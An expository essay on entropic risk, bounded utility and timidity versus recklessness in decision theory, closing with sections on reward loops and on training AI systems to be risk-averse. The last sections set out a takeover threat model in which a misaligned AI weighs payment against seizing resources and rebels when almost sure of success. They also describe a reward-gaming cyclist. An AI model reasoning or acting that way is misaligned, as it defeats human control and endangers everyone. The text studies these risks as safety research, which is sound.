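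*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) measures a strategy's robustness by the smallest average number of disturbances an adversary needs to lower the agent's chance of success to a given threshold. Each disturbance overrides the agent's action, as a gust of wind might push a drone off course, and counts as a cost of 1. As with the coin toss, the adversary's best plan may be random. In one example, it always interferes in the first state and interferes with probability 0.2 in the second, for an average of 1.1 disturbances.

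Sometimes the adversary can keep the agent from its goal only by interfering forever. Every successful plan for the adversary then has an infinite expected cost, so the total can't be used to tell which of the agent's strategies are harder to disrupt. Grover and colleagues instead compare the long-run number of disturbances per step.

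## What this ranking commits an agent to

An agent that ranks strategies by entropic risk can put a price on any chance of infinite reward short of certainty. When the chance q is small, so is the price. The bonus for it is (1/γ) log_b(1/(1 − q)), and since ln(1/(1 − q)) = q + q²/2 + q³/3 + …, this is about

q/(γ ln b).

With b = 2 and γ = 1, a one-in-a-million chance of infinite reward is worth about 1.44 millionths of a unit, so the agent would accept a wager like Pascal's only if the stake were also tiny.

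### Finite rewards against large chances

The price can also seem low when the chance is large. Suppose a strategy yields an infinite total with probability q and nothing otherwise. Its score is then just the bonus, so a sure reward of c units beats it whenever

q < 1 − b^(−γc).

For b = 2 and γ = 1, this gives the following exchange rates:

| Sure reward | Equally good chance of an infinite total |
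|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1023/1024, or about 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 − 2^(−100) |

The agent prefers 100 units for certain to a gamble on an infinite total, even if the gamble fails only once in 10³⁰ attempts. If a unit is a dollar, this preference is very hard to defend.

Lowering γ makes the agent more willing to risk large sums, but it also makes small sums worth almost nothing compared with slim chances of infinite reward. Suppose we call a verdict moderate if the equally good chance is between 1% and 99%. Then b^(−γc) must be between 0.01 and 0.99, so c must be between (1/γ) log_b(1/0.99) and (1/γ) log_b 100. Changing γ raises or lowers both limits, but the upper one is always ln 100 / ln(1/0.99) ≈ 458 times the lower one, whatever b is.

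Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for training AI systems to be cautious about resources, compares two values of α in the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth in dollars and α plays the role of γ in base e. At α = 0.01, the window runs from about $1 to $460, and the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the whole universe. At α = 0.000001, the window runs from about $10,000 to $4.6 million. The AI is then nearly risk-neutral about $1,000, since it is roughly indifferent between that sum and a coin toss for $2,001. But it would give up a sure $1,000 for a 0.1% chance of an infinite total. The more cautious AI would require a chance of more than 99.99%.

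Other bounded utility functions keep the equally good chance moderate over a wider range of sure totals. With x/(1 + x), a sure total of c is as good as a c/(1 + c) chance of an infinite total. That chance is between 1% and 99% when c is between 1/99 and 99, a range of 9,801 to 1. But no continuous bounded utility function keeps the chance moderate for every c. As c grows, its utility approaches that of an infinite total, so the chance tends to 1. As c approaches 0, so does the chance.

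### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every way of ranking gambles has an unpleasant consequence of this kind. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹. The ticket fails, and the person dies that night.

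Every trade looks good, yet the whole sequence looks terrible. A theory of which gambles are better must therefore have one of these properties:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, there is a larger finite payoff that is better to have with that probability.
- Timidity: however strictly we define "close", there are a payoff x and two close probabilities P > P′ such that x with probability P is no worse than any finite payoff with probability P′.
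- Non-transitivity: some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight cut in its probability. Finitely many slight cuts bring the probability from 1 down to any positive level. If the theory is also transitive, the long shot at the end is better than the sure thing at the start, so the theory is reckless. (Recklessness also goes by the name "Fanaticism", which Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, uses.)

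Entropic risk is transitive because it gives each gamble a number, and it is timid. A payoff of x with probability P has an average utility of P(1 − b^(−γx)), while no payoff with probability P′ can have more than P′. So nothing can compensate for the lower probability, not even an infinite total, once

x ≥ (1/γ) log_b( P/(P − P′) ).

For a cut of 0.1%, with b = 2 and γ = 1, this happens at 9.97 units. If a unit is a year of life, the agent accepts the devil's first trade, refuses the second and keeps its ticket for 10 years of life. If γ is divided by 1,000, the agent makes only three more trades and stops at 10,000 years.

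### Reasons to accept timidity

Recklessness about finite payoffs leads to an obsession with infinite ones, by an argument from Beckstead and Thomas. For any sure payoff x and any small probability p, recklessness implies that some finite payoff y with probability p is better than x. An infinite payoff is better than y, so an infinite payoff with probability p is also better than x. Bartha had to assume this preference, but here it follows from attitudes to finite payoffs, transitivity and a weak dominance principle.

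Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the obsession with infinity by describing a civilisation that is almost sure that infinite payoffs are impossible. It can spend its resources on a utopia or on research into achieving an infinite payoff. If it is obsessed with infinity, it will probably spend nearly everything on the research and continue despite repeated failure, unless it becomes completely certain that success is impossible. An agent with a bounded utility function gives up the research once the chance of success is low enough.

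Unbounded utilities cause trouble even when every payoff is finite. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes Lin, who values money linearly and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg gamble. A stranger offers her a ticket for a separate gamble of the same kind, plus $100, in exchange for hers. The trip to make the trade costs $50, which the extra $100 more than covers, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she could have foreseen that her strategy was certain to leave her worse off than staying at home.

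Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any question with finitely or countably many possible answers, each with positive probability. If B is at least as good as A given every answer, and better given at least one, then B must be better than A overall. With b = 2 and γ = 1 per dollar, for instance, Lin's ticket has an entropic risk of 2.83, so she would make the swap after any result. Bounded real utilities always satisfy the principle.

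However, the principle supports only part of what entropic risk does. Russell and Isaacs prove that it allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others, as long as we can represent their values by lists of bounded numbers that the agent compares in order. An agent could therefore compare the chances of infinite reward first and use the exponential utility of finite totals to break ties. This agent would avoid Lin's mistake but would give up any finite amount of reward for the slightest increase in q.

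Unlike this ranking, entropic risk satisfies the continuity axiom, but Russell and Isaacs think the axiom's main attraction is that it makes the mathematics easier. Someone who wants small chances of infinity to count for little needs a better reason than that. The example of the civilisation that sacrifices its utopia seems more persuasive to me, and to anyone who finds its choice absurd.

### What timidity costs

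Timidity also affects choices in which no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin tosses. One gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is close to the upper limit, a timid person chooses the first toss to avoid the extra second of misery. Entropic risk has the same effect. With b = 2 and γ = 1, it ranks a coin toss between 30 units and 1 unit above a coin toss between an infinite total and 0.99999999 units.

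The losses that matter so much can be unlikely. In another of their examples, a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. In the next version, a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 otherwise. In the version after that, it saves 100,000 or 998 with the same probabilities, and so on. Each step looks like a clear improvement. If b = 2 and 1/γ is 100 lives, the agent accepts the first step but refuses the second, because it cares more about one life in an event with probability 0.1% than about 90,000 lives in an event with probability 9.9%.

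Beckstead and Thomas also object that a timid agent's choices depend on distant events it cannot influence. If many good things have happened in remote galaxies, the world may already be close to the upper limit, and helping people here would add almost nothing. Exponential utility avoids the simplest form of this objection because a background total that is independent of the agent's own payoffs, like past rewards, does not affect how the agent ranks its options. As Forethought points out, only exponential and risk-neutral agents can ignore such a total.

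The objection applies again when the background and the agent's own payoffs depend on the same event. Suppose 50 units exist elsewhere with probability ½. The agent can either add an infinite amount if they exist, or add 50 units only if they don't, with an overall probability of one in a quadrillion. With b = 2 and γ = 1, it chooses the 50 units, although the infinite amount is 500 trillion times as likely. People who buy insurance also care most about the cases in which they would otherwise have little, but much less strongly than this.

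An agent with exponential utility that refuses a gamble once will also refuse any number of independent copies of it, because the entropic risk of a sum of independent rewards is the sum of their entropic risks. For example, with b = 2 and γ = 1, a coin toss for 5 units or nothing scores 0.956, so the agent prefers a sure 1 unit. It also prefers a sure 1,000 units to a thousand such tosses, which yield 2,500 on average and less than 1,000 with a probability below 10⁻⁸⁰. Forethought counts this consistency as an advantage, because an AI cannot reason its way out of caution by considering how often it will face similar choices, but it is a serious drawback for an agent that is only supposed to collect reward.

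Russell and Isaacs discuss two older objections to bounded utility. The philosopher Vann McGee argued that it would require us to give up a thousand years of happiness, starting at some future date, for a Snickers bar today. This assumes that the bar adds the same amount of utility whatever else happens. That assumption fails for an exponential utility of the total. Between two sure totals, the agent always prefers the larger one, so it keeps the thousand years.

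The other objection applies in full. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine a Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension of his life. But if a dollar is worth 0.001 units, an agent with b = 2 and γ = 1 prefers the dollar to a 0.05% chance of living forever. Russell and Isaacs find Methuselah's preferences reasonable and leave the dispute open. They also distrust intuitions about very large numbers, citing an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000, but that is a reason to doubt the intuitions on both sides.

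Finally, adding even a small unbounded term can make a bounded utility function unbounded. A weighted sum of utility functions is unbounded above if any one of them is, provided that the others do not cancel it. Beckstead and Thomas use this fact to argue that a person who gives any credence to a reckless theory, and who handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, must be reckless too. Similarly, adding x/10¹² to the utility function 1 − b^(−γx) again gives every strategy with a positive chance of infinite total reward an infinite average utility.

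### An attitude to risk or a measure of worth

How objectionable these choices are depends partly on what the exponential curve represents. It could measure how valuable each total reward is, in which case, with b = 2 and γ = 1, 10 units already have 1023/1024 of the value of an infinite total. Or it could describe an attitude to risk. An infinite total may then be far more valuable than 10 units, but the agent insists on being almost certain of getting it. Both readings produce the same ranking of strategies, so we cannot determine which is right from the agent's choices between gambles.

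The first reading is natural if the agent can use only a limited amount of reward, as when rewards stand for spare parts and a machine needs only a few. It is less plausible for years of life or lives saved, since saving a life doesn't seem to be worth less because others have already been saved. The second reading doesn't assume that additional reward is worth less, but it requires a justification for extreme caution in cases like the coin tosses. It fits well with the version of the formula from the finance literature that uses an imaginary opponent, where reward counts linearly and all the caution comes from distrust of the probabilities.

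Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, the theory that Easwaran generalises, keeps worth and risk apart. A utility function measures worth, and a separate function R adjusts the weight of probabilities. If utility is linear, a coin toss between 2 units and a larger amount x scores

2 + R(½) · (x − 2).

Since R(½) is positive, the score grows without limit as x does. No R, however cautious, gives "risk" a finite value in the four-state example. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that in this theory only a bounded utility function prevents recklessness, and that such a bound is more naturally a claim about how much outcomes are worth than an attitude to risk.

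On either reading, the curve does not show how hard an agent will work. Forethought notes that if going from 10 to 11 dollars adds more utility than going from 1,000 to 1,001, this implies only that the agent prefers a coin toss between 11 and 1,000 dollars to one between 10 and 1,001. The agent may still work as hard for the thousandth dollar as for the tenth.

### Certain loops and better chances

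Entropic risk changes nothing when an agent can reach endless reward with certainty. A guaranteed loop that yields a reward of 0.01 per step still ranks above a guaranteed total reward of one million and ties with every other guaranteed loop, even if the loop serves no purpose.

If two strategies have equal finite parts and neither is certain to yield infinite reward, the one with the larger chance of it ranks higher for every γ. The incentive to improve that chance doesn't fade as the chance approaches 1, because each tenfold cut in the probability of missing the loop adds the same bonus. With b = 2 and γ = 1, even an agent that is almost sure of its loop would accept a loss of up to 3.32 units on every run in return for such a cut, since the loss makes no difference to an infinite total.

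### Reward loops in learning agents

Designers of learning agents have created reward loops by accident. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a well-known case. A simulated cyclist received extra reward for progress towards a goal but lost nothing for moving away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in small circles near the start.

To see how entropic risk would affect such an agent, suppose each lap of the circle earns 1 unit, after which the cyclist falls for good with probability f. Riding to the goal gives a sure 10 units. Circling earns 1/f on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward circles if f is below 1/10. With b = 2 and γ = 1, the entropic risk of circling is log₂(1 + 1/f), which exceeds 10 only if f is below 1/1,023. At f = 1/1,000, an agent that maximises entropic risk therefore rides to the goal, even though circling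 would earn 1,000 units on average. If practice then lowers f below 1/1,023, the agent goes back to circling.

Ng, Harada and Russell solve this by changing the reward. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as its closeness to the goal. Without discounting, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so moving away subtracts exactly as much as moving back adds. The extra rewards around any closed loop therefore sum to zero and give the agent no reason to circle, whatever criterion it uses. If all runs end in states with the same potential, the extra rewards add the same constant to every total, so by the delta property the ranking by entropic risk doesn't change.

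### Training AI systems to be risk-averse

Forethought proposes risk aversion as a safeguard in case an AI system develops goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI might try to seize vast resources. If it is risk-neutral and thinks it has a 50% chance of success, it would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe. If it is risk-averse with α = 0.01, the $394 from the earlier example is enough, equivalent to about 10 cents a day. The proposal concerns enormous but finite wealth, but an infinite prize would hardly change the calculation because the utility function is bounded.

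By the same formula, the safeguard works only while the AI considers payment more likely than a successful takeover, so an AI that is almost certain of success will still rebel. Raising α doesn't prevent this, and raising it too far makes the AI so cautious that it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, so its caution has to carry over to much larger ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small language model, choose cautiously at low stakes, then offered it gambles with far higher stakes. Before training, the model chose the safe "Cooperate" option 2% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the desired answers,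 raised this the most, to around 70%. Training on preferred and rejected answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activations raised it to 39%. The caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude.
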